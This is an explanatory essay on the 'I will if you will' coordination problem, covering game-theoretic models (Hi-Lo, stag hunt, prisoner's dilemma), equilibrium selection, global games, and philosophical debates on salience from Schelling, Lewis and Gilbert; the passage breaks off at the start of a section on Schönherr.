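# The "I will if you will" problem in coordination and the solutions proposed for it

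## The problem and the games it arises in

The "I will if you will" problem arises in coordination when two agents would both gain by acting together and each is willing to act only if the other is. An agent that will do its part if and only if the other agent does or will do its part is a *conditional cooperator*. Two conditional cooperators may both do nothing, even though both are willing to act together. Philosophers encounter the problem when they ask what it takes for several people to share one intention. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, find it in some of their simplest models, and computer scientists have found it in programs that inspect each other before deciding whether to cooperate.

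Suppose two people are considering a walk, and each says to the other, "I will if you will". Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, discusses an exchange of this form and the worry that neither person will ever act, because each has made acting depend on the other's action. He avoids the worry by reading "if you will" as "if you are willing", so that each speaker waits only for the other's commitment. But the worry remains for the many real cases in which each person will act only if the other acts.

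Written out, the two conditions are:

- A acts if and only if B acts.
- B acts if and only if A acts.

Four things can happen. If A goes for the walk and B stays at home, A has broken A's condition (B did not come) and B has broken B's (A went). The same holds with the names swapped. If both go, both conditions hold. If both stay at home, both conditions hold as well, and just as fully. In fact the two lines are a single statement, in the way that x = y and y = x are a single equation, and one equation in two unknowns makes them equal without fixing their value. More people do not help. When three friends each go if and only if the other two both go, the only consistent outcomes are still everyone and no one. (A mathematician would call each of these outcomes a fixed point: an assignment of actions that agrees with every agent's condition at once.)

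Philosophers have made the same point about intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* presents the objection that when each person's intention depends on the other's, refraining is as reasonable as acting. Rachar (2023), in *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency*, gives a version that he credits to Abraham Roth. Suppose A intends to walk if B intends to, and B intends to walk if A intends to. By substitution, A intends to walk if A intends to walk, which is trivially true and leaves A as undecided as before. Rachar accepts that this argument defeats some kinds of conditional intention, but not all.

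### Three difficulties

The "I will if you will" problem involves at least three separate difficulties, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

*Underdetermination* is the logical fact that both-act and neither-acts fit the two conditions equally well. It doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Two lamps on a circuit that keeps them alike can likewise be both on or both off, and lamps have no beliefs. To remove underdetermination, a solution has to supply a selector, which is some ground for choosing both-act over neither-acts, and both agents have to use it. If A settles on acting and B settles on not acting, A will go for the walk alone.

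The *regress of expectations* is about belief. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store and have no plan for where to meet. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) they are Robert and Liz, the store has four floors, and Robert hopes to find Liz on the second. He should go there only if he has a high enough expectation that she will. She will go there only if she has a high enough expectation that he will. So he needs an expectation about her expectation of him, and, since she reasons in the same way, an expectation about her expectation about his expectation of her, with no last step. What would stop the regress is an expectation that does not lean on a further one, or else something that delivers every level at once. (Schelling's own suggestion was that some meeting places are so obvious that both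 will think of them.)

*Deadlock* is a problem of timing in which each agent waits for the other to go first, so nobody starts. Velleman's worry that action never gets started is an example. A solution has to supply an agent who goes first, a signal on which both move together, or a condition that can hold before anyone has acted.

The two cases differ in practice. Robert and Liz are both walking about the store and neither is waiting for the other to act, so they are not in deadlock. They lack a reason to expect each other on one floor rather than another. Two friends who have agreed on a walk, by contrast, can get stuck standing in the hall. Both want to go, and each is sure the other will follow once he reaches for his coat, but neither moves because each is too polite to reach first. A whistle would get the friends moving, but it would not help Robert and Liz, who would set off at the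 same moment for different floors.

### Best replies, equilibrium and common knowledge

Game theory gives a way to state these difficulties with numbers. A *payoff* is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome, given everything the agent cares about. A *best reply* is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which each agent's choice is a best reply to the others'. If Robert and Liz both go to the second floor, neither would have done better by going elsewhere, so this is an equilibrium. But so is meeting on the first, third or fourth floor. The definition can be used to check whether a given combination of choices is an equilibrium, but it doesn't explain how the players come to expect that combination, so the regress remains when a game has several equilibria.

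Game theorists call a fact *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late, but each think they are the only one who knows. Once one of them says so aloud, they all know that they all know.

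The extra levels of knowledge can change what people do. Suppose several people at a barbecue have eaten spareribs, and exactly two of them have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see her own face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Everybody already knew that somebody was messy, since each messy diner could see the other. But until the announcement, neither messy diner knew that the other knew it. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons that if she herself were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at once. Since the other did not, each concludes that she herself is messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

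If Robert and Liz had common knowledge that both will go to the second floor, each would have a decisive reason to go there. But they may have complete common knowledge of the store's layout, their wish to meet and each other's good sense, and still have none about which floor either will choose.

### Four games

Most cases of the problem fit one of four games. In each, two players choose between two options, and neither sees the other's choice before making her own. The games are symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoffs. The last column gives the probability a player must assign to the other choosing the first option before that option becomes her own best reply.

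| Game (first option, second option) | Both choose first | Both choose second | She chooses first, other second | She chooses second, other first | First option is best if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination (left, right) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Hi-Lo (high, low) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | no probability is enough |

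In a game of *pure coordination*, such as the department store with two floors, the players' interests coincide entirely and neither way of matching is better than the other. Each player wants to do whatever she thinks the other is more likely to do, which is the simplest form of the regress.

*Hi-Lo* adds the condition that matching on high is better for both players than matching on low. It seems obvious that both should choose high, but both choosing low is also a Nash equilibrium, because a player who is sure the other will choose low gets 1 by matching and 0 by choosing high. Reasoning by best replies gives each player only the conditional advice to choose high if the other will, which they already had at the start.

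In the *stag hunt*, joint action is best for both players, but acting alone is worse than playing safe. The story comes from Rousseau, who described hunters after a deer, any of whom would leave to chase a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, turned it into the payoffs in the table: 4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting it alone, and 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does. He finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who get nowhere unless both row, and for whom rowing alone is the worst result. Hunting stag together and both hunting hare are equilibria. Skyrms points out that, with these payoffs, a player need not be very pessimistic to choose hare. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either can expect 2 from stag (half of 4) and 3 from hare.

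The 3/4 threshold also applies at each level of the regress. A should hunt stag only if A is at least three-quarters sure that B will. The same is true of B, so A must be at least three-quarters sure that B is at least three-quarters sure of A, and so on. With more hunters, each must be much surer of every other. Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand could hardly do it, and Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt with a thousand players. Suppose that the project fails if one person stays away, that the payoffs are those in the table, and that people turn up independently of one another. Then a participant must be about 99.97 per cent sure of each of the 999 others before joining in makes sense.

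In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the other cooperates, defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 3. If the other defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. The gain from defecting is 1 in either case, so a player's beliefs about the other don't affect which choice is better. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

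### Where assurance is not enough

In the first three games, a player who is sure that her partner will go left, choose high or hunt stag does best by doing the same. Her own payoffs make her a conditional cooperator, and the only obstacle is doubt about what her partner will do. Economists sometimes call the stag hunt the assurance game, a name that Skyrms traces to Amartya Sen. The name fits because each player lacks assurance that the other will hunt stag.

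The prisoner's dilemma is different in kind, because a player does better by not cooperating even when the other is certain to cooperate. Hume gave the example of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help to harvest it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them Fiona and Alan, and Fiona would have to help first. If she does, Alan's harvest is already in when he decides whether to help her. He gets a payoff of 3 if he helps and 4 if he stays at home, so he stays at home. Fiona can work this out beforehand, so she does not help him, and both lose corn that they could have saved.

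The farmers' example also shows how much the solution to deadlock depends on the game. In the stag hunt, a hunter runs little risk by setting out first if the other can see her go and she cannot turn back, because the other then does best by following, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. Much the same is true of pure coordination and Hi-Lo. Two players in one of these games get stuck only if neither can make a visible and final first move, or if each has adopted a rule of never going first. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, going first is too risky for Fiona.

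A player in a prisoner's dilemma who chooses by the payoffs in the table cannot sincerely say "I will if you will". If a player does mean it, the table may have left something out. Suppose Alan would feel bad enough about letting Fiona down to take 2 off his payoff. Defecting when she cooperates is then worth 2 to him instead of 4, so his best reply is to cooperate, which is worth 3. If Fiona feels the same way, they are really in a stag hunt. Alternatively, something may hold the player to the conditional policy even when defecting would pay more. A solution for the prisoner's dilemma has to bind the player in this way as well as provide the assurance, and the other player has to be able to see that the player is bound, or she will have no reason to rely on it.

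Repetition is the most familiar source of such a hold. Skyrms takes up an argument from Hobbes and Hume that people who expect to meet again have to consider their reputations. Suppose that after each round there is a probability of 0.6 that the same two players will play another, and that each player has only two policies to choose from: Always Defect, or Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and defects from then on. Skyrms uses slightly different payoffs, but with those in the table two Trigger players can expect a total of 7.5 each and two defectors 2.5 each. If a defector plays against a Trigger player, the defector can expect 5.5 and the Trigger player 1.5. Trigger is now the best reply to Trigger, but Always Defect is still the best reply to Always Defect. In Skyrms's view, repetition has turned the problem of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma into the problem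 of cooperating in a stag hunt, where each player has good reason to cooperate if she expects the other to, but still needs some ground for expecting it.

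## Why reasoning about each other's expectations does not settle it

A player cannot work out whether the other will cooperate just from knowing that the other is rational, wants the better outcome, and knows that her partner is the same. This is true even in Hi-Lo, where the players want exactly the same thing and neither could gain by letting the other down.

### Following the chain

Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, describe two tennis doubles partners who have not discussed the next serve. The server can aim wide or down the centre line, and her partner has to prepare for a return from one or the other. They are twice as likely to win the point if both choose wide as if both choose centre, and they have no chance if they choose differently. This is a Hi-Lo game, with wide as the high option and centre as the low one.

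Let p be the probability the server assigns to her partner choosing wide. Serving wide is then worth 2p to her and serving down the centre is worth 1 − p, so wide is better when p is above 1/3, the Hi-Lo threshold. That threshold is low, but her partner makes the same calculation about her, so she needs to be more than 1/3 sure that he is more than 1/3 sure she will choose wide. He will be that sure if he is more than 1/3 sure that she is more than 1/3 sure he will choose wide, so she has a further expectation to justify, and so on.

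Every premise in this chain is an expectation about the other player. The facts of the case (the odds, and the wish to win the point) yield the figure of 1/3 at the first step and only that same figure at each later step. If somebody at the tenth level were certain of wide, and everyone knew it, every level below would come out as wide, but certainty of centre would carry down in the same way.

In the stag hunt, where the threshold is 75 per cent, the chain is also easier to break. Suppose A has no doubts about B's good will, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is only 70 per cent sure of A. A player who is 70 per cent sure is below the threshold and should hunt hare. A must therefore allow at least a 30 per cent chance that B will hunt hare, so A is at most 70 per cent sure of B and should hunt hare too. A's doubt about B's confidence is enough to cause this, even if neither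 player prefers hare or is unreliable.

Colman and colleagues reject an argument that tries to stop the regress by starting from ignorance. In this argument, the server has no idea what her partner will do, so she treats his two options as equally likely. Wide is then worth 1 and centre 1/2, so she serves wide, and he reasons in the same way. They object that the argument contradicts itself. If it were valid, both players would know that it was, so the server would be certain that her partner will choose wide, although she began by assuming that the probability was 1/2. They also reject a more careful version by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which each player may believe that the probability of high is *at least* 1/2. Nothing in the game supports 1/2 rather than 3/4 or 1, and to assume 1 is to assume the conclusion. The argument is also suspect because even odds favour hare in the stag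 hunt, so anyone who accepts it for high in Hi-Lo has to accept it for hare as well.

### What common knowledge of rationality rules out

Game theorists usually assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, which might seem to supply all the levels at once. They work out what follows from this assumption by removing strategies in rounds. In the first round, they remove every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about what the other player will do, because a rational player will never use it. In the next, they remove every strategy that is a best reply only to beliefs that give some probability to a strategy already removed. They continue until no more strategies can be removed.

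Ruling out choices that are never a best reply settles the prisoner's dilemma at once, because cooperating is never a best reply. In Hi-Lo, the first round removes nothing, because high and low are each a best reply to some belief about the other player, so the second round has nothing new to work with. The same is true of stag and hare in the stag hunt. A player in Hi-Lo can justify choosing low by saying that she expects her partner to choose low, because he expects her to, because she expects him to, and so on. If both players reason this way, each gets half of what they could have had, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

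### Hodgson's puzzle and Gauthier's answer

David Hodgson discovered the Hi-Lo puzzle in his *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), and the economist Michael Bacharach later gave the game its name. Many philosophers then held that rule-utilitarianism (follow the rule that would do most good if everyone followed it) was equivalent to act-utilitarianism (do the act that will do most good). In Hodgson's game, the payoffs measure the overall good, which is all that either player cares about. Two rule-utilitarians both choose high. Two act-utilitarians find only that high does most good if the other chooses high and low does most good if the other chooses low, so their reasoning doesn't settle which to choose, even though neither is selfish.

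In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden retells the puzzle with two footballers. A has the ball and can pass left or right, and B can run left or right to meet it. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, 11 per cent if both go right, and none otherwise. The day before the match, their coach tells them both to go right. When A asks why, the coach says it gives them the best chance of a goal, and A objects that this is true only if B goes right too. The coach points out that B has heard the same advice, but A replies that the coach has given B no more of a reason than he has given A. The coach is telling the pair what they should do together, while A wants to know what he should do given what he expects of B.

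The philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer Hodgson in "Coordination" (1975). He thought Hodgson had shown only that act-utilitarianism sometimes leaves a choice undetermined, and that a further principle could settle it. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it is at least as good for every player and better for some. Under Gauthier's Principle of Coordination, if one equilibrium payoff-dominates all the others, each player should do her part in it. The principle selects only equilibria, so following it is always a best reply when the others follow it. Gauthier also thought it fit the spirit of act-utilitarianism, which is concerned only with the consequences of particular actions and seeks to maximise utility.

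Sugden disagrees, because an act-utilitarian asks what *his* action will bring about, while the principle is about how the *players*, in the plural, should act to maximise utility. Gauthier could reply that each player does maximise utility by following the principle as long as the other follows it, but whether the other will follow it is the original puzzle. Sugden compares Gauthier's approach to imagining an authoritative book that lists the rational choice for every game without giving reasons. If everybody accepted such a book, its advice would have to be a Nash equilibrium, because a reader who could foresee the other's choice would depart from any other advice. But a book that recommends high and a book that recommends low would both meet this condition. Sugden concludes that Hodgson was right. If the Principle of Coordination is a principle of rationality, it belongs to a kind of rationality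 that can answer the question "What should we do?", which is the starting point of team reasoning.

In *Initiating Coordination*, Weirich (2007) still looks for a solution in individual rationality. He agrees that agents who perform an act only when that act maximises utility are stuck in Hi-Lo, since neither will move toward an equilibrium before the other does. They cannot even commit to high, because committing makes high more likely, and they have no reason yet to want that. He proposes that rational agents choose intentions first and acts afterwards. Forming an intention can have good effects of its own, and a player whose partner knows of her intention and goes along with it then has a reason to carry it out. This may well be how a commitment sustains itself once made. But Weirich openly assumes that the agents begin with some knowledge about themselves and each other. He does not explain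 how they acquire it, and a player who already knows that her partner will foresee her intention and follow it has no regress to stop.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to write something close to the authoritative book in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One of their two principles, payoff dominance, is the idea behind Gauthier's principle. In the stag hunt, it picks the outcome where both hunt stag, which gives each hunter 4 rather than 3.

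*Risk dominance* compares equilibria by how much a player loses if she alone switches. If both hunt stag and one switches to hare, she gets 3 instead of 4 and loses 1. If both hunt hare and one switches to stag, she gets 0 instead of 3 and loses 3. In a game with two players and two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant by a wide margin.

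| Game | Payoff dominance picks | Loss from leaving the first equilibrium alone | Loss from leaving the second alone | Products of losses | Risk dominance picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination (left, right) | neither | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | neither |
| Hi-Lo (high, low) | high | 2 | 1 | 4 and 1 | high |
| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | stag | 1 | 3 | 1 and 9 | hare |

Neither principle helps Robert and Liz in the department store. Even where the principles apply, one can ask why a rational player should follow them.

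The justification for payoff dominance was weak from the start. Harsanyi and Selten made it an axiom, and Colman and colleagues report that the two intended this as a temporary workaround and acknowledged that it explained nothing. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) remark that the usual arguments for payoff dominance "almost amount to simply postulating collective rationality". They also doubt that players should always follow it. Suppose you can take a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept. The better equilibrium is for both to accept, but van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

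Risk dominance has a fuller justification. Harsanyi and Selten imagined an outside observer who doesn't know how confident each hunter is that the other will choose stag, and who treats every level of confidence from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A hunter chooses stag only if her confidence is above 3/4, so the observer forecasts stag with a probability of 1/4. The hunters adopt this forecast as their first expectation of each other. Given this forecast, stag has an expected payoff of 1 and hare a payoff of 3, so both choose hare. But the forecast depends on an assumption about ignorance much like the one that failed for the tennis players, and van Damme and Carlsson call this approach somewhat ad hoc.

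Choosing between the two principles is also a coordination problem. A hunter should hunt stag if she is more than 3/4 sure that her partner follows payoff dominance, and hare if she thinks he follows risk dominance. Each principle is good advice for players who expect each other to follow it, but the same was already true of hunting stag and of hunting hare. Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first, but in 1995 Harsanyi adopted risk dominance as the criterion instead.

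### A little private uncertainty

Global games provide a way to derive which equilibrium players will choose, which the two principles only postulated. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small private error. A strategy is dominated if some alternative does better whatever the other player does. For games with two players and two options, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that as the errors shrink towards zero, repeatedly removing dominated strategies leaves the players with only the risk-dominant choice.

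The stag hunt version can be worked out by hand. Two hunters still get 4 each if they hunt the stag together, and a hunter who tries it alone still gets 0, but they are slightly unsure what a hare is worth. Each looks around the forest and forms an estimate that is right on average. Before they look, the hare is equally likely to be worth any amount from somewhat below 0 to somewhat above 4.

A hunter who estimates that hare is worth more than 4 hunts hare whatever the other does, because even a successful stag hunt pays only 4. Now take a hunter whose estimate is just under 4. The other's estimate is as likely to be above hers as below it, so there is nearly an even chance that it is above 4 and that he will hunt hare. Stag is then worth little more than 2 to her and hare almost 4, so she hunts hare too. Both hunters can work this out, so the level above which everybody hunts hare drops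 a little below 4, and the same argument applies to a hunter just under the new level. This repeats until the level reaches 2, because a hunter exactly at the level can expect at most 2 from stag, half of what a successful stag hunt pays.

A matching argument starts from low estimates. A hunter who thinks a hare is worth less than 0 hunts stag whatever the other does. A hunter whose estimate is just above 0 then hunts stag too, and repeating the argument extends this to higher estimates. The two arguments meet at 2. If hares are really worth 3 and the errors are tiny, both hunters estimate about 3 and hunt hare, although both would prefer to hunt stag together. Smaller errors add more rounds to the argument but do not change the meeting point.

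Of the proposals so far, this one comes closest to giving an individual a reason. The chain of expectations ends in a premise that is not an expectation about the other player, since a hunter with an estimate above 4 need not think about her partner at all. But the proposal changes the problem, because the hunters must lack common knowledge of the payoffs and must regard the extreme cases as possible. It is hard to see what the extreme case would be in the football example, since a pass to the right is useless when the team-mate has run left, however good the chance on the right might have been.

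Whether uncertainty leaves a single equilibrium also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Van Damme and Carlsson consider hunters who each have an independent chance of meeting an unusually tempting hare. With two hunters, an ordinary hare worth 3 and a chance of at most 1/4, hunting stag unless tempted and always hunting hare are both still equilibria, so this uncertainty does not select between them. The global game's agreement with risk dominance also disappears when the group grows. Suppose three hunters are all needed for the stag. By van Damme and Carlsson's formulas, the global game switches from stag to hare when a hare is worth more than 1.33, while Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance switches at about 1.53. If a hare is worth 1.4, the global game therefore selects hare and risk dominance selects stag. For games with more players and more actions, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner found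 in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that vanishing errors still leave a single outcome, but which one may depend on fine details of the errors.

It would also be odd to credit actual hunters with this reasoning. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through a similar game about two investors and show how to reach the answer without the rounds of reasoning. Each player behaves as if the share of others taking either action were equally likely to be anything from none to all. Morris and Shin present this as a short cut for economists predicting outcomes, and say it is not an adequate account of how the players reason. With two players, the short cut gives even odds that the other player takes either action. A player at the switching point in a global game derives those odds from what she knows about the errors, whereas the tennis server simply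 assumed them.

### "But people choose high"

Colman and colleagues cite experiments in which more than 96 per cent of players chose high, so a practical reader may feel that none of these principles is needed. The regress ends for a player who knows that figure and expects her partner to be typical, because she puts the probability that her partner will choose high far above 1/3. But she bases this estimate on a record of what people do rather than on reasoning about anyone's expectations.

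The figure still needs explaining, because most of the people behind it presumably had no such record to consult. If each chose high because she expected others to, their expectations were as groundless as the tennis players'. If they had some other reason, it is the one Hodgson and Gauthier were looking for, and the figure does not show what it was. The reason may be modest. In level-k reasoning, a player best-replies to someone who reasons one step less, and the steps end in a non-strategic choice. That could explain the behaviour without showing that fully rational players would do the same. Bacharach (2006), in *The Hi-Lo Paradox*, thought it ironic that a theory so central to the study of coordination cannot straightforwardly explain some of its simplest forms. A record of 96 per cent choosing low would give a newcomer an equally good reason to choose low, yet hardly anyone thinks the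 two choices are equally sensible for players with no record.

People coordinate easily in Hi-Lo, but not in every game with a best equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson point to experiments in which subjects frequently failed to coordinate on the outcome that was best for everyone. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* describes a game with two options in which only half the subjects chose the one favored by both payoff dominance and risk dominance. Two players facing an unfamiliar game can look to what people did in other games, but that helps them only if each expects the other to draw the same lesson.

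## Whether salience gives a rational agent a reason to act

To find each other in the department store more reliably than by luck, Robert and Liz must use some feature of the store, or of their life together, that the payoffs don't reflect. If only one floor has a lost-and-found desk, for example, they might both go there. An option is *salient* when it stands out from the alternatives, and a *focal point* is an option on which people's expectations converge because it is salient to them. People clearly do coordinate in this way, but philosophers disagree about whether doing so is rational.

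### A clue that both can read

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City without having agreed on a place and with no way of getting in touch. The other person had the same instructions. Schelling told the Richmond Fed in a 2005 interview that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating. Most respondents chose Grand Central Station, and when he also asked for a time, nearly all chose noon.

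Grand Central is no better a meeting place than many others. According to Schelling, players choose it by looking for a clue that each can expect the other to read in the same way, which is different from guessing what an average person would do. People asked to pick any positive number choose 3, 7, 13, 100 and many others. When they have to match each other, the most common choice is 1, which about two-fifths of Schelling's respondents gave. Looking for everybody's favourite number turns up too many candidates, but a player may notice that 1 is the smallest positive whole number if she looks for a rule that would lead two people to a single number.

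A good clue therefore has to be unique as well as prominent. Houses may be the most prominent things on a map, but if there are three of them, two people who each head for a house have only one chance in three of meeting. A lone crossroads would be a better choice. Clues also depend on the people and the period. Only mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular field. *Is Grand Central Station still a focal point?*, a 2005 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, doubted that the station was still the obvious choice, since its author often visited Manhattan but had not been to the station for about twenty years.

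Schelling observed that people use salient details to coordinate, and he argued that they should, because a theory of correct play has to do at least as well as people manage without it. Suppose you have to guess which card I have named from a pack of 52. I should choose at random if I want you to fail, but that is the worst thing I can do if I want you to succeed. In that case I should name a card that stands out because of its name or associations.

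### Precedent and shared evidence

The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's idea in *Convention* (1969). For Lewis, a convention is a regularity by which people in a population keep solving the same coordination problem. Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* retells Lewis's example from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, each would get a busy signal, and if both waited, the call would not resume. The convention was that the original caller rang back, though the opposite rule might have worked too.

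Lewis treated precedent as one source of salience: a solution stands out because it is the one people reached last time. He thought that people tend to repeat what worked when they have no strong reason to do otherwise, and that they expect this of each other. He also explained how one shared piece of evidence can support every level of expectation at once. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, reconstruct his theory formally, and Schönherr (2021), in *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, sets out the main steps with a simple example. Two friends, A and B, want to have lunch together at either McDonald's or Wendy's, and they have always gone to McDonald's. A fact *indicates* something to a person if having reason to believe the fact gives her reason to believe the other thing too. Lewis's account then needs four conditions:

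1. A and B both have reason to believe that they have always gone to McDonald's.
2. This record indicates to both of them that they both have reason to believe it.
3. The record indicates to both of them that they will go to McDonald's again.
4. Both have reason to believe that they share the same background information and standards of inference, so that the record indicates the same things to each.

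The record gives A reason to expect B at McDonald's. A also has reason to believe that B knows the record and draws the same conclusions from it, so A has reason to believe that B expects A there. Because A and B share standards of reasoning, the record also gives B reason to believe that A expects B there, and A has reason to believe that B has reached this conclusion. The same step produces each further level of expectation. Cubitt and Sugden, among others, call a fact that works in this way a *reflexive common indicator*.

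This improves on the tennis partners' chain of reasoning, in which each expectation had to rest on a further expectation, because every level now rests on the record. But it still depends on the third condition, an inference from what people did to what they will do. As Sugden points out, Lewis relied on a human tendency to repeat what has worked and did not try to prove that the tendency is rational. Lewis also recognised that any new case resembles past cases in innumerable ways. The history of Oberlin fits "the caller rings back", but it equally fits "the caller has rung back until today and will wait from tomorrow". Precedents are useful only because people tend to notice the same few resemblances and ignore the rest.

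### Gilbert's objection

Lunch companions and telephone users can rely on what they did before. In *Rationality and Salience*, Gilbert (1989) considers agents without such precedents to examine whether salience alone gives a rational agent a reason to act.

A kidnapper holds two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has a board with red, blue, yellow and purple buttons. If both press the same colour at 12.15, they go free; otherwise they die. The kidnapper tells them this over a loudspeaker and then plays the radio. An announcer is describing a birthday party for the President where the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and all the food will be red. Red now stands out for both Sally and Joe, and this is common knowledge.

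Gilbert assumes that Sally and Joe are rational in the game theorist's sense. They make no mistakes in reasoning, use all the relevant information they have, act on the balance of reasons, and try to do as well as they can by their own preferences. All this is common knowledge too, and they know nothing else that bears on the choice. Her argument can be laid out in five steps:

1. Red stands out for both Sally and Joe.
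2. Sally has a reason to press red rather than another colour only if she has reason to think that Joe will press red.
3. The fact that red stands out does not tell her that Joe will press it. As a rational agent, he will do so only if he has a reason.
4. Joe has a reason to press red only if he has reason to think that Sally will.
5. Whether Sally has a reason to press red is what she was trying to find out, so her attempt to reason as Joe does brings her back to where she began.

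The argument still holds if Sally reasons with probabilities. With four equally good colours, red is her best choice if she thinks Joe is even slightly more likely to choose it than each of the others, but she has no reason to think so. Gilbert notes that if Sally simply started with a high probability that Joe will choose red, she could just as well have started with a high probability for blue.

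The philosopher Jane Heal argued that choosing the salient option is the only way to coordinate, or at least the easiest and most reliable, and that this gives each person a good reason to choose it. Gilbert answers that Sally and Joe would coordinate equally well if both pressed blue. She accepts that if anything they know can help them, it must be the fact that red stands out, but it doesn't follow that this fact does help them.

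Gauthier proposed instead that players could redescribe their situation so that each can only go for the salient choice or choose at random. If Sally and Joe both go for red, the salient colour, they are sure to match. If either chooses at random, they have one chance in four. Sally therefore loses nothing by going for red, and she gains if Joe does the same. Gilbert objects that Sally has no reason to redescribe the game this way unless she has reason to think that Joe will. If Sally instead described her options as pressing blue or pressing at random, the same calculation would favour blue.

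### Salient for the wrong reason, or in more than one way

Gilbert also describes cases in which the salient option is the wrong one. In one, the announcer says instead that Joe Smith and Sally Brown are both phobic about red and will avoid it at any cost. Red now stands out from the other three colours because of a report that neither of them will press it. They should choose among the other three, and if each chooses at random, they have a one in three chance of pressing the same one.

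In another version, the announcer first describes the birthday party and then reports that Sally is "salience-shy" and tends to avoid whatever stands out. Even if this is false, Joe has reason to believe it, and Sally knows he has, so both have reason to avoid red. Red's salience might still count in its favour and be outweighed by the report, but this explanation is difficult to believe in the phobia case, where the same fact both draws attention to red and rules it out.

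Several options can also be salient at once, under different descriptions. Suppose Sally and Joe have only two buttons, and the loudspeaker has just mentioned red. Red is then the colour that they have just heard mentioned, and blue is the colour that they have not. Each description picks out exactly one button. With four buttons this problem doesn't arise, because "the colour not mentioned" fits three of them. (Bacharach later built a theory around the ways players describe their options.)

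Sugden gives an example in which two descriptions of the same experience lead to opposite advice. A newcomer to Oberlin has made four calls that were cut off, and each time he rang back and got through at once. Now somebody has rung him and the line goes dead. He should ring if he describes his experience as "I ring back", but wait if he describes it as "the caller rings back". "I ring back" comes to mind more easily, but Sugden recommends the other description, because the people of a large town are unlikely all to be following a rule about one newcomer, whereas both people on any call know who made it. Sugden adds that if "the caller rings back" never occurs to the newcomer, he should keep ringing back, because four successes suggest that his habit fits whatever the others are doing. That advice is sensible given what he knows, but in this case he would get a busy signal because the caller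 would be ringing too.

### Predicting what people will do

The most direct reply to Gilbert is that if Sally thinks people tend to choose what stands out, she can predict that Joe will press red. Lewis suggested that people might choose the salient option as a last resort, expect each other to do so, or expect each other to expect it.

The tendency need not be strong. Suppose Sally thinks that one person in ten would press red simply because it stands out, and that the rest are equally likely to press any of the four buttons. The probability that Joe will press red is then 32.5 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent for each other colour, so red is her best reply. If Joe makes the same calculation, they both go free. This argument also deals with the phobia case, because the announcement changes what Sally should predict.

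Gilbert accepts that creatures with suitable instincts could use salience to coordinate without fail. But she argues that Sally's reason would then come from a belief about how Joe is likely to behave, which Gilbert's example excludes. Without that belief, salience would still give Sally no reason to act.

The reply also requires that somebody choose the salient option without a reason, or at least that people think somebody will. Lewis observed that the belief alone is enough. If Sally and Joe each think that the other would fall back on red, both will press it, even if neither has any such tendency. Gilbert finds this disturbing, since each would wrongly believe they were the only one acting on reasons. She thinks it more plausible that each of us feels a pull towards what stands out, assumes that others feel it too, and sees no reason to resist. We may then mistake the pull for a requirement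 of reason.

A weak tendency to choose the option that stands out is much less useful in the stag hunt. Suppose some people choose stag because it stands out, and the rest are equally likely to choose stag or hare. The probability of stag would exceed 3/4 only if more than half of all people chose it because it stands out. If only one in ten did so, the probability would be 55 per cent and a hunter should still choose hare, although the same tendency would be enough to save Sally and Joe.

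### Can both players reason from the same fact?

In Lewis's account, each friend predicts the other's behaviour from a public fact and also assumes that the other reasons in the same way. Schönherr argues that they cannot do both at once.

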